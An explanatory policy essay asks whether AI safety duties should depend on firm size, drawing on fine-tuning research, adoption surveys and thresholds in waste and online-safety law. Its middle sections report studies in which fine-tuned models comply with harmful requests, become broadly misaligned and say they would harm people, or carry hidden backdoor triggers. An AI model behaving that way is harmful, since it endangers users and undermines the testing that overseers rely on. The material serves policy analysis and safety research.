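# Should AI Safety Duties Depend on the Size of the Deploying Firm?

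## Fine-tuned language models, their deployers and the duties at issue

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. Training a large model from scratch costs far more than most businesses can afford, so a business that wants its own chatbot usually adapts another organisation's model. A start-up with a few employees can do this in days, and its chatbot can then answer millions of people.

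Governments have long exempted small businesses from some workplace safety, environmental and data protection requirements, often because paperwork is a greater burden for a firm with few people to do it. Lawmakers face the question of whether to do the same for small businesses that offer adapted language models to the public. The answer depends partly on what the duties are and who would have to carry them out.

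### Base models and fine-tuning

A base model is a general language model that one organisation trains and others adapt or build on. It consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how probable the model makes each possible next word. The organisation sets the weights by running the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting them slightly, so that the words that actually come next in the text become more probable. It then usually trains the model further to answer questions helpfully and refuse dangerous requests. Some engineers use "base model" only for a model that has not yet had this further training, but businesses mostly start from one that has.

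Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller set of examples. A firm might collect five thousand questions about medicines, each with a pharmacist-approved answer. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of −log p(y|x) over all five thousand pairs, where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives approved answer y to question x. This makes the approved answers more likely, along with their tone and vocabulary. The sum covers only those five thousand questions, but the model uses the adjusted weights to answer every question afterwards, so fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour that the firm never meant to change.

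In a 2025 report for business customers, quoted by the software company Tessl, OpenAI compared an ordinary GPT model to "a store-bought suit" and fine-tuning to "the tailored option". The comparison explains the purpose of fine-tuning but misrepresents how it works, because a tailor can take in the waist without changing the sleeves, while fine-tuning a model for one task can also change its behavior on others.

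Much of what firms call customising involves no fine-tuning. A firm can write standing instructions for a model, or attach pages from a drug leaflet to each question, without changing the model's weights.

### Three routes to the public

The simplest route is to call a hosted model, whose weights the supplier keeps on its own servers. The firm's app sends each customer's question there, along with the firm's instructions, and displays the response. Any filters the supplier runs stay in place, and the supplier can cut off a firm that misuses the service.

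A firm can also fine-tune through a supplier's service. It uploads its examples, and the supplier runs the training and hosts the resulting model for that firm alone. The firm never holds the weights. The supplier can inspect the examples and reject bad ones.

This route depends on the supplier continuing to sell the service, and one large supplier is phasing it out. OpenAI announced on 7 May 2026 that it was restricting self-serve fine-tuning. According to an email that a customer quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start new training runs until 6 January 2027, and their existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. A firm using one of these models will then have to switch to another at a time OpenAI chooses, and its tests of the old model will be of little use in assessing the new one.

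The remaining route is for a firm to download a developer's published weights and fine-tune them on its own or rented computers. No supplier has to see the training examples, the finished model or the conversations, and nobody outside the firm can switch the model off. The developer may not know that the firm exists. Some of OpenAI's departing customers will presumably take this route, though others will go back to a hosted model without fine-tuning or find another supplier.

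A developer builds or supplies a model or AI system, and EU law calls it the "provider". A deployer uses the system in its own business or offers it to customers. A firm that only calls a hosted model is a deployer. A firm that fine-tunes a model has changed it, so it may also count as a developer, and statutes differ on when that happens.

### Two invented firms

Suppose two firms each use a fine-tuned model to answer the public's questions about medicines. Firm A has 12 staff and handles 3 million conversations a year. Firm B has 5,000 staff and handles 100,000.

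Firm B has more than four hundred times as many employees as Firm A, but Firm A's model handles thirty times as many conversations. If both models give dangerous advice in one conversation in ten thousand, Firm A's gives it 300 times a year and Firm B's gives it 10 times. Firm A would need an error rate thirty times lower than Firm B's to match Firm B's total, and it has far fewer people to work on that.

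The contrast between the two firms is deliberately extreme. Many small firms have small audiences, and for them the question is less pressing. But software lets a firm with few staff reach many people, to a degree that is hard to match in a factory, where the people most exposed to the machines are largely employees. A lawmaker who borrows a headcount rule from workplace safety needs to consider Firm A.

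### What a deployer might have to do

Seven duties come up most often in proposals and laws about AI. For a medicines chatbot they would look roughly like this.

| Duty | In practice | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Put several hundred questions with known answers to the model, and hold it back until the dangerous errors are gone | Conduct |
| Monitoring | Read a sample of live conversations and correct the faults that turn up | Conduct |
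| Human review | Pass risky questions, such as a child's overdose, to a pharmacist | Conduct |
| Notice to users | Tell people that a machine is answering and that it can be wrong | Conduct |
| Incident reports | Tell a regulator when an answer has contributed to harm | Documentation |
| Impact assessment | Set down before launch who could come to harm, and how | Documentation |
| Records | Keep test results, logs and a history of model versions | Documentation |

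A conduct duty requires a firm to act safely, while a documentation duty requires it to record, assess, report or prove what it did. A rough test is to imagine that the firm carries out the duty and then loses all its files in a fire. If its customers are still safer than they would otherwise have been, the duty was one of conduct.

Some duties are hard to sort. A notice to users is only text, but it reaches people when they are at risk, and a warned customer may ring a pharmacist before taking the second tablet. An impact assessment is paperwork, but writing one sometimes leads a firm to notice a danger it would have missed, and that benefit would remain even if the document were destroyed. Incident reports do little for the firm that files them, but they may help everyone else a good deal if a regulator spots the same fault at six firms that share a base model.

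Still, the distinction matters for small firms because a lawmaker can waive documentation duties and keep duties of conduct. Firm A could owe the same testing as Firm B without having to write it up. But this would make the testing duty harder to enforce, since an inspector who arrives after an accident and finds no records cannot easily tell whether a firm tested or only says it did. A lawmaker who waives the paperwork therefore needs another way to check.

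Conduct duties are not necessarily the light ones, either. If each firm had to send one conversation in a hundred to a human reviewer, Firm B would have 1,000 reviews a year to spread among 5,000 employees, while Firm A would have 30,000 to spread among twelve. At five minutes each, Firm A's reviews would take 2,500 hours a year, which is more than a full-time job. This burden grows with the number of conversations, as the danger does, whereas an impact assessment might take either firm about the same number of hours however many people use the product.

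Testing is also a practical problem because small firms often rely on their supplier's tools for it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 30 November 2026 as the closing date for Evals, its platform for scoring a model's answers, and OpenAI told customers to move to another tool, Promptfoo. The change will be a nuisance for a firm with a dozen engineers, but it could end regular testing at a firm with one unless somebody insists on continuing.

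### The possible answers

A lawmaker can exempt firms below some size threshold from a duty altogether, or lighten the duty for small firms with shorter forms, later deadlines or fewer items to assess. When the load rises in steps as firms or risks grow, the arrangement is called tiering. The law can also treat all firms alike, or give small firms different duties. For example, it could let Firm A skip its own full round of tests if it uses a model that the supplier has already tested for questions about medicines.

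Lawmakers don't have to choose the same one of these for all seven duties. A law could coherently exempt Firm A from impact assessments but hold it to the same testing as Firm B. The reverse would also be coherent, though it is hard to think of a reason for it. The dispute over "small business exemptions" would shrink considerably if each side said which duties it had in mind.

### How many small firms use AI

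Official surveys in the United States and Europe find that large firms use AI more than small ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of U.S. firms with at least 250 employees used AI in spring 2026, compared with fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees. The figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Bureau runs every two weeks.

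Use has risen since then. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) used an AI model to calculate his own averages of the Bureau's data for each size class over the six surveys up to 4 October 2026.

| Employees | Share of US firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
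| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Firm A would fall in the 10–19 row. The rate of AI use varies little among firms with fewer than 50 employees, though it is slightly higher in the smallest size class than in the next two. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports from the same data that 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in the latest survey, compared with 24.6% of all businesses.

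The gap is wider across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 2025, 52.0% of large firms there used AI, compared with 17.4% of small firms and 20.2% of firms overall (OECD, 2026). *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports that the gap between large and small firms grew from 23.4 percentage points in 2023 to 34.6 in 2025. In the European Union, the overall rate is 20.0%, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's open-data portal.

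Most businesses that use AI are not large. The overall OECD adoption rate is close to the rate for small firms because most of the firms counted are small. Based on the averages, large firms can be at most about 8% of the businesses in the OECD figures and about a fifth of those that use AI. An exemption for all other firms would therefore cover most businesses that use AI, though quite possibly not most of the people those businesses serve.

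The American figures are uncertain. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the survey's response rate at around 10% from November 2025 to February 2026, though that still left about 117,000 businesses. The survey covers only businesses with employees, so it excludes a lone programmer with a popular medicines app. The results also depend heavily on the wording of the question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms said yes that September. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and by February 2026 the share was around 30%, as Willison notes. Since October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence", after an executive order changed the government's vocabulary, and the series may well jump again.

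### What the figures leave out

The bigger problem is that the Bureau's regular question covers any use of AI. A dentist whose receptionist uses a chatbot to edit emails counts the same as Firm A, and the dentist is much more typical. Bonney and colleagues found that 85% of firms whose workers use generative AI in their tasks used it for writing or editing. Sales and marketing was the most common business function for AI use.

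Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, comes somewhat closer to measuring fine-tuning. Its indicators, reproduced in AllThatStats' *Artificial intelligence by NACE Rev.2 activity*, include whether a firm's own employees modified commercial or open-source AI software. But employees can modify software without changing a model's weights, and the indicator does not cover fine-tuning by contractors. In 2021, before the present generation of chatbots, 53% of the EU enterprises that used AI bought it ready-made, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024).

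The most direct evidence on small firms, though also the least reliable, comes from a survey by Bianchini and colleagues. It asked businesses with fewer than 250 staff to name the most advanced kind of AI they used. Three quarters named off-the-shelf tools, 5% customised AI, and 3.6% agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks. The survey had 1,240 responses, about three quarters of them from Japan, from firms that the OECD reached through online platforms such as Amazon and Rakuten. Customised AI is not necessarily fine-tuned, and the firms that had it used it mainly to predict customer demand (39%) and automate processes (34%), which are very different from advising the public on medicines. Deployers like Firm A are therefore probably a small minority of small AI users, but it would be rash to estimate their share from this sample.

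In that survey, only 7% of small firms had an external expert check their cybersecurity at least once a year, and 46% had minimal security measures or none. This suggests that most of these firms would have to introduce regular outside review to meet an AI duty that depended on it.

A legislator who set a threshold of 50 employees could therefore use figures like these to estimate how many AI-using firms would fall below it. But the legislator would have to guess how many of those firms had fine-tuned a model and opened it to the public, and how many people were asking those models questions.

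## What fine-tuning changes about a model's safety

A fine-tuned model is often less safe than the model it came from, even when the training data are harmless, which is one reason it matters how many small firms fine-tune models. The size of the loss varies considerably with the model, the data and the test. A firm that only checks whether its chatbot has got better at its job will probably miss the loss.

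### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses to refuse requests, and often nothing in the training preserves those refusals. If all of Firm A's examples pair an ordinary question about medicines with a helpful answer, the training doesn't penalize the model for also becoming more willing to help someone forge a prescription.

Researchers can see part of this inside the model. As a model reads a request, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Averaging the activations for many harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones gives a "refusal direction", r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless). The further a request's activations lie along r, the more likely the model is to refuse. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and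 colleagues (2026) compared Llama 2, whose weights Meta released in 2023, with a version fine-tuned on medical data. The signal along the refusal direction was about a quarter weaker in the medical version. Almost none of the loss came from the weights of the layer they examined, so that layer was receiving a weaker signal from earlier layers.

How new the training answers are to a model seems to affect its safety more than the training itself. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on public sets of questions and answers, then repeated the training with the same questions but the model's own answers. The model trained on its own answers complied with far fewer harmful requests than the one trained on the public answers. This finding is of little help to businesses, which usually fine-tune a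 model to get answers it would not otherwise have given.

### The 2023 experiment on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, collected 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited. They gave the requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and to Llama 2, before and after fine-tuning the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions with helpful answers. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5.

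| Model | Training data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

In the first row, the number of seriously harmful responses rose from about 18 to about 105 out of 330. Training on deliberately harmful examples did far more damage, but that is sabotage rather than carelessness. Mixing several hundred examples of proper refusals into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of seriously harmful responses to 20–22%, still roughly four times its original rate.

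Both models are long out of date, and neither data set looks much like a firm's customer records. But the basic result has held up on somewhat newer models. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 and Mistral models on the same two data sets, five times each, and found that compliance with 440 unsafe requests rose in every case.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can make a model give harmful answers even when nobody asks for something harmful, so weakened refusals are not the only risk. For *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements that it would harm people. A model trained on secure code did not give such answers.

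The best-known figure from the experiment is that 20% of answers were misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that this figure comes from eight questions the experimenters picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The fairer number is 6%, the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Training a chatbot on bad advice is more plausible than training it on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect in GPT-4o by training it on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Correct answers on the same subjects did not cause it. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than absurd ones, and a hurried reviewer is more likely to miss them. For health advice, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the training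 answers were wrong. Firm A's pharmacist would presumably notice that error rate, but a firm might miss it if another model wrote its training answers and no pharmacist checked them.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o. But among 12 models with published weights, only two showed it consistently after training on insecure code, and both had more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four model families tested, including the newer GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5. But its two Qwen models also have more than 200 billion weights, and the test used the same eight hand-picked questions. A small firm that fine-tunes a small model on code probably faces little risk from this problem.

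Several remedies seem to take little work. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment score of a GPT-4o model that had been misaligned by training on insecure code to 0.1% by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. In five of the seven cases where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment in open models, a version saved earlier in training was not misaligned and already had at least 90% of the coding skill. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six small models trained on an equal mix of bad advice and ordinary conversation became clearly misaligned.

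When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned. Stopping training early could not prevent this without losing more than a tenth of what the training was meant to teach. The training was meant to teach recklessness, so the result has little bearing on a firm that trains on sound answers. But it does suggest that a firm with bad medical data can't rely on stopping early to prevent misalignment.

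### Medical, legal and customer-service models

Most firms that fine-tune a model will use correct, ordinary data from their own field. Paramkusham's *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) describes the experiment closest to what a small firm might do, adapting three small models to health care, law and finance on a consumer graphics card. For the two models that already refused harmful requests, the share of 200 such requests they failed to refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest rise was in Google's Gemma 2 after health care training, from 1.5% to 11.8%. That model also lost more than a tenth of its score on a test of common misconceptions. The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the harmful requests even before fine-tuning, so a firm that chose it would have had a safety problem whatever data it used.

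Most other medical comparisons also find that fine-tuning makes models less safe. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in multi-turn Japanese conversations, gives the Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights a safety score of 5.60 and a medical fine-tune of it 4.50. The score for the 32-billion version falls from 6.40 to 4.85. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one medical family, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than the models it was built from, while three others were less safe. Medical fine-tuning evidently doesn't always reduce safety, but a firm has no grounds to assume that a fine-tuned model will be as safe as the original.

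The choice of test also matters. Chhabra and colleagues tested medical, legal and financial models that others had published, first on 100 general harmful requests and then on harmful requests specific to each model's field. They also tested a repair that copies the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights without further training. The table gives the share of requests that each model did not refuse.

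| Fine-tuned model | General requests | Requests in its field | In its field, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 0% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 1% | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% | 71.8% | 7.0% |

A firm could run the general test on the medical Llama model, see a perfect result, and release a chatbot that complies with more than a quarter of harmful medical requests. The comparison leaves out the original models, so some of these failures may predate the fine-tuning. The repair helped in every case, though hardly at all for the financial Llama model, and it raised wrongful refusals of harmless requests by at most 1.3 percentage points.

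Other attempts to preserve safety have gone worse. Paramkusham tried three methods, and none made the two models with working refusals any safer. One method, which mixed a public set of "safety" conversations into the training, raised the failure rate by a further 9.6 points on average. Most of those conversations were helpful answers rather than refusals. A small firm that downloaded the same data set in good faith could easily make the same mistake.

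*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) describes a customer service model whose developers first rewarded only good service and later rewarded safety as well. The later stage cut the rate of critical business risks on their benchmark from 31.1% to 8.7%. In daily human checks of live conversations after launch, the rate was below 0.05%. Benchmarks tend to concentrate on difficult cases, so the benchmark percentages above don't predict how often real customers would be harmed.

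### What a small deployer can check, and what it costs

The most useful check is for the firm to ask the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning and see what got worse. The questions should include both ordinary questions and harmful requests from the firm's own field, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful requests. They should be in the languages customers use. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers hundreds of models in nine languages and finds that similar harmless data can affect safety differently depending on the languages used for training and testing.

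Reviewing the answers is a bigger obstacle than finding tools or paying to run the tests. Public test sets and scoring programs exist, as do toolkits made for this purpose, such as *SafeTuneBed* (2025) and *SafeTune* (2026). Running the tests is also cheap. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the hosted price of one strong model as $2 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $10 per million written. At 300 tokens a question and 1,000 an answer, asking 500 questions five times each would cost about $27. A fine-tuned copy may cost more to run, but not enough to make the tests expensive. However, a pharmacist who spent one minute on each of the 2,500 answers would need 42 hours to review them.

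A bigger difficulty is that dangerous answers may be rare. If a model gives one with probability p, the chance that n independent test questions reveal none is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 500 questions, that chance is still 5% when p is 0.6%. So a clean result on 500 questions doesn't rule out that rate, which at Firm A would mean 18,000 dangerous conversations a year. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in ten thousand, the firm would need about 30,000 clean answers.

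Generating that many would cost around $320 at the same prices, but the pharmacist would need 500 hours to read them all. A second model could screen them first for another $100 or so. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the safe answers, the pharmacist would have about 300 of those to read, which is a day's work. This seems feasible even for a firm of twelve if the second model rarely misses a dangerous answer, which the firm would have to check separately. The test would cost Firm B, with its 5,000 employees, about the same.

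Automatic scoring can be badly wrong. In Paramkusham's first round of results, a Llama model appeared to fail on 70% of harmful requests after legal training, but the true figure was 10%. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and the model's refusals used curly ones. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) likewise shows that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the benchmark and the model used as judge. Somebody therefore has to read a sample of the raw answers, even when the scoring tool is good.

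A firm also needs to test its model again each time it retrains it. Fraser and colleagues found that two training runs that differed only in their random starting point could produce models that complied with 73% and 82% of unsafe requests. Last month's test therefore doesn't cover a model retrained this month.

### Hosted fine-tuning and downloaded weights

Downloadable models used to be much weaker than hosted ones, which was a reason, besides cost and convenience, to stay with a hosted model. That gap is now small. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up how long ago a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group,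 puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

Few small firms could run the best of these on their own machines. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the Korean news site Wikitree (송, 2026). Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, so a firm of twelve would have to rent the hardware. The models in Paramkusham's experiment needed between 6 and 10 gigabytes for training. Most of the evidence on ordinary fine-tuning comes from models of about that size or a few times larger, and it is uncertain how well that evidence applies to a model as large as Kimi.

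If the firm has downloaded the weights, it can save versions during training and keep the last safe one, and it can apply a repair like the one Chhabra and colleagues devised. On a closed service like OpenAI's, it can do neither, but it can sometimes adjust the training settings. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code in much smaller steps than the default, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the coding performance.

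A supplier of hosted fine-tuning can screen the training data, although screening will not catch harmless examples that weaken the model's safety. It could also add refusal examples to every customer's data, as Qi and colleagues proposed. But *SafeTuneBed* notes that suppliers do not repeat their expensive safety training after a customer's fine-tuning, so they in effect assume that the model will still refuse what it refused before. Hosting alone therefore does not guarantee that anyone has tested the fine-tuned model.

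Only the supplier can run some checks. Wang and colleagues used part of GPT-4o's original training data to build a tool that reads the model's activations, and found an internal pattern associated with toxic characters. The pattern strengthened when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though ordinary questioning still showed no misalignment at that level. Customers don't have that training data and can't see those activations. A supplier can also compare many customers' models and notice when one kind of data repeatedly causes problems, which is an argument for having suppliers share what they find.

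A firm takes on a further risk when it downloads a model that a stranger has fine-tuned. Qi and colleagues showed that someone can train a model to behave well until a request contains a particular phrase. Their example model gave seriously harmful responses to 4% of test requests without the phrase and 63% of those with it. A deployer that doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to find it by testing.

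In principle, then, a firm that downloads weights can check and repair more than a firm that relies on a supplier, but it needs someone who knows how. *Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses* (2026) observes that small businesses with customer-support chatbots generally have no AI or security engineers.

### Whether small deployers cause more harm

These experiments show that fine-tuning can make a model less safe, but none of them compares firms. The mechanism is the same at Firm A and Firm B. The argument that small firms do more harm depends on their having fewer people to notice and fix the damage. That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The remark about missing engineers describes the intended customers of one chatbot platform and is not a measurement. The OECD survey that found weak security at many small firms was about cybersecurity and included no large firms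 for comparison.

Individual incidents are weak evidence on whether safety duties should depend on firm size, because they occur at both large and small organizations. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a much smaller American charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa after users complained that it had given them dieting advice. Neither case is known to have involved fine-tuning.

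What a lawmaker would want is an incident rate for each size of deployer, and there does not appear to be one. It would be a simple fraction:

incident rate = harmful conversations at deployers of that size ÷ all conversations at deployers of that size

Collections such as the AI Incident Database give a rough count of incidents, the numerator of an incident rate. They draw heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to write about a famous airline than about a start-up with twelve staff. The denominator, the number of conversations, is missing because the official surveys count firms instead.

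How dangerous one firm looks compared with another depends heavily on the denominator. At equal error rates, Firm A had 300 dangerous conversations a year and Firm B had 10. Firm A looks 30 times as dangerous per firm and 12,500 times as dangerous per employee, but the two are equal per conversation. Only the per-conversation comparison measures how carefully each firm runs its model.

Requiring firms to report incidents would improve the numerator of the incident rate, and firms could supply the denominator by reporting their conversation counts, which most presumably log already. If the law exempted small firms from reporting both, regulators would have no way to find out whether the exemption was safe.

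## Ways to measure a firm's size

A lawmaker who wants lighter duties for small firms has to decide what makes a firm small. Headcount and revenue indicate roughly how much work or expense a firm can bear. The number of people its product affects, or the amount of hazardous material it handles, indicates how much harm it could do. Some AI laws instead use training compute, the number of calculations needed to train a model, or the cost of that training.

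Staff count and number of conversations handled can rank firms in opposite orders. In an invented example, Firm A has 12 staff and handles 3 million conversations a year, while Firm B has 5,000 staff and handles 100,000.

| Measure | Proxy for | How easily a regulator can check it | Which firm is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Staff available to do the work | Easily, from payroll records | B, by about 400 times |
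| Revenue | Ability to pay | Easily, from accounts and tax returns | B, almost certainly |
| People affected | Potential harm | With some trouble, from the firm's own logs | A, by about 30 times if customers of both return equally often |
| Quantity of the hazardous thing | Potential harm, including its severity | Easily if it can go on a scale, otherwise not | A, by about 30 times if customers ask similar questions |
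| Training compute or cost | The model's capability, or the developer's resources | Easily for one developer, with difficulty if several firms trained the model | Neither, if both fine-tune the same model in the same way |

Changing the threshold can't fix a poor choice of measure. No headcount threshold can cover Firm A, which has 300 dangerous conversations a year, without also covering Firm B, which has 10.

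### Headcount and revenue

Headcount is familiar and easy to check, and lawmakers have used it for some record-keeping duties in workplace safety and data protection. The law has to specify whether contractors and part-timers count, but that is manageable. The bigger problem is that headcount is a poor indicator of how many people a chatbot reaches.

A firm with few staff can reach a large audience. In early 2023, the website of Midjourney, whose model makes pictures from written descriptions, listed 11 full-time staff. More than ten million people had joined its server on Discord, the chat service through which customers then used the model. That March, people used Midjourney to make widely shared fake photographs of Donald Trump being arrested and Pope Francis in a white puffer coat. A rule exempting firms with fewer than 50 employees would have exempted Midjourney.

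Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters, had roughly 130 staff and 20 million monthly users in 2024. It would have counted as small under a threshold of 250 employees. That August, the company announced that it would use other firms' models more, alongside its own. In October, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to his death.

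Both firms are unusual, and they began by training their own models, which takes more money and specialists than fine-tuning. A firm that only fine-tunes could presumably reach as many people with fewer staff.

Revenue would have been a better measure of Midjourney's size, since the company reportedly took in about $200 million in 2023. But revenue misses products that are free or whose developers live on investors' money. If Firm A charged 50 cents a conversation, it would earn $1.5 million a year. If it charged nothing, it would probably attract more users but look even smaller. Firm B might be a pharmacy chain with $1 billion in sales, almost none of which came from its chatbot. Its revenue would show that it could afford a safety duty, but not how necessary one was for its chatbot.

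### Weighing the hazard

American rules on hazardous waste use a more direct measure of danger. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sorts businesses by the weight of hazardous waste they generate in a calendar month, and that weight determines which rules apply to them, according to EPA's *Categories of Hazardous Waste Generators*.

| Category of generator | Ordinary hazardous waste per month | Acutely hazardous waste per month |
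|---|---|---|
| Very small | 100 kg or less | 1 kg or less |
| Small | More than 100 kg, less than 1,000 kg | 1 kg or less |
| Large | 1,000 kg or more | More than 1 kg |

A business that exceeds either limit for a small generator counts as a large one, so slightly more than a kilogram of acutely hazardous waste puts it in the same category as a tonne of ordinary hazardous waste would. A separate limit of 100 kg applies to soil and residue from spills of acutely hazardous waste.

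EPA classifies hazardous waste generators by how much waste they produce each month, regardless of staff or revenue. A company with 5,000 employees that produces 50 kg of ordinary hazardous waste a month is a very small generator, while a two-person workshop that produces 1,200 kg is a large one. The categories apply to each site rather than to the whole company, since EPA issues identification numbers site by site.

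Very small generators of hazardous waste don't need an identification number, but according to the EPA they must still identify all their hazardous waste, never hold more than 1,000 kg of it at once, and make sure it goes to someone authorised to handle it. These are mostly conduct duties, so the lightest category keeps the parts of the law that protect people most directly. States can be stricter.

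A similar scheme for medicines chatbots might use 10,000 and 100,000 conversations a month as its limits. Firm A has 250,000 conversations a month and would be large, while Firm B has about 8,300 and would be very small. The scheme could also have a lower limit for the most dangerous subjects, such as overdoses. If EPA's thousandfold ratio applied here, that limit would be 100 conversations a month. If one conversation in a hundred concerned an overdose, Firm A would have 2,500 a month and Firm B would have 83.

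The analogy is weakest on measurement. Two inspectors with a scale will agree on the weight of a drum of solvent, but one firm may log an hour's exchange as a single conversation while another logs each question separately. A person or another model must also decide which conversations were about overdoses. A law on chatbots would therefore need many more counting rules than hazardous waste law, which already needs some. For example, EPA tells generators to include waste in "satellite accumulation areas", the small collection points near where the waste is produced.

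A count of dangerous answers would depend on how carefully a firm searched its logs, even though such answers are closer to the actual harm. A firm that searched carefully would find more of them and move into a stricter category, while a firm that never looked would stay in the lightest one. EPA's categories largely avoid this problem because they depend on how much waste a business generates, including residue from spills, rather than on how much harm the waste does.

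### Counting users

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and search engines, uses the number of people reached. A service with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, has to assess the risks it poses to society and pay for independent audits, among other extra duties. This threshold is meant for giants. If every one of Firm A's conversations were with a different European, it would still have only 250,000 users a month, or one 180th of the threshold. (A medicines chatbot would not normally count as a platform under the Act anyway.)

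The Act also combines reach with firm size in a way that AI lawmakers could copy. It exempts platforms from many of the ordinary platform duties if the firm running them has fewer than 50 employees and at most €10 million in turnover or assets. A platform that the EU designates as very large loses the exemption, however few people run it. Exempt firms must still give regulators their user numbers on request. A similar rule with a much lower limit on users would cover Firm A.

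Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has a similar structure, and the law firm Bristows (2026) compares its categories to the EU's very large platforms. Communications regulator Ofcom estimates that the British law covers over 100,000 services. All of them have duties concerning illegal content and, where relevant, the safety of children. Services in three categories have more. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* gives the thresholds:

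| Category | Average monthly UK users | Features also required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 34 million | A system that recommends content |
| 1 (alternative) | More than 7 million | A recommender system and a way to forward or share posts |
| 2A | More than 7 million | A search engine, other than certain specialised ones |
| 2B | More than 3 million | Private messages between users |

The features serve as a crude measure of danger, since a post travels further on a service that recommends and forwards it.

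User counts have practical problems. In the parliamentary debate on the thresholds, recorded by Hansard (2025), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones said the Act does not define a "user" clearly enough for a reliable count. The regulations average users over six months, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) set out, so an established service that jumped from 1 million users to 10 million would need five months at the higher level before its average passed 7 million. A new service would not get this delay, because its average starts at launch. Chatbots can grow very quickly, so a lawmaker might prefer EPA's single month, though firms would then move in and out of categories more often.

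### The dispute over "small but risky" services

The British thresholds have been controversial because they leave out small services that do a lot of harm. The original bill required the government to define Category 1 by both user numbers and features. In July 2023 Baroness Morgan persuaded the House of Lords to change "and" to "or", so that ministers could designate a service for its features alone. The government at the time accepted the change.

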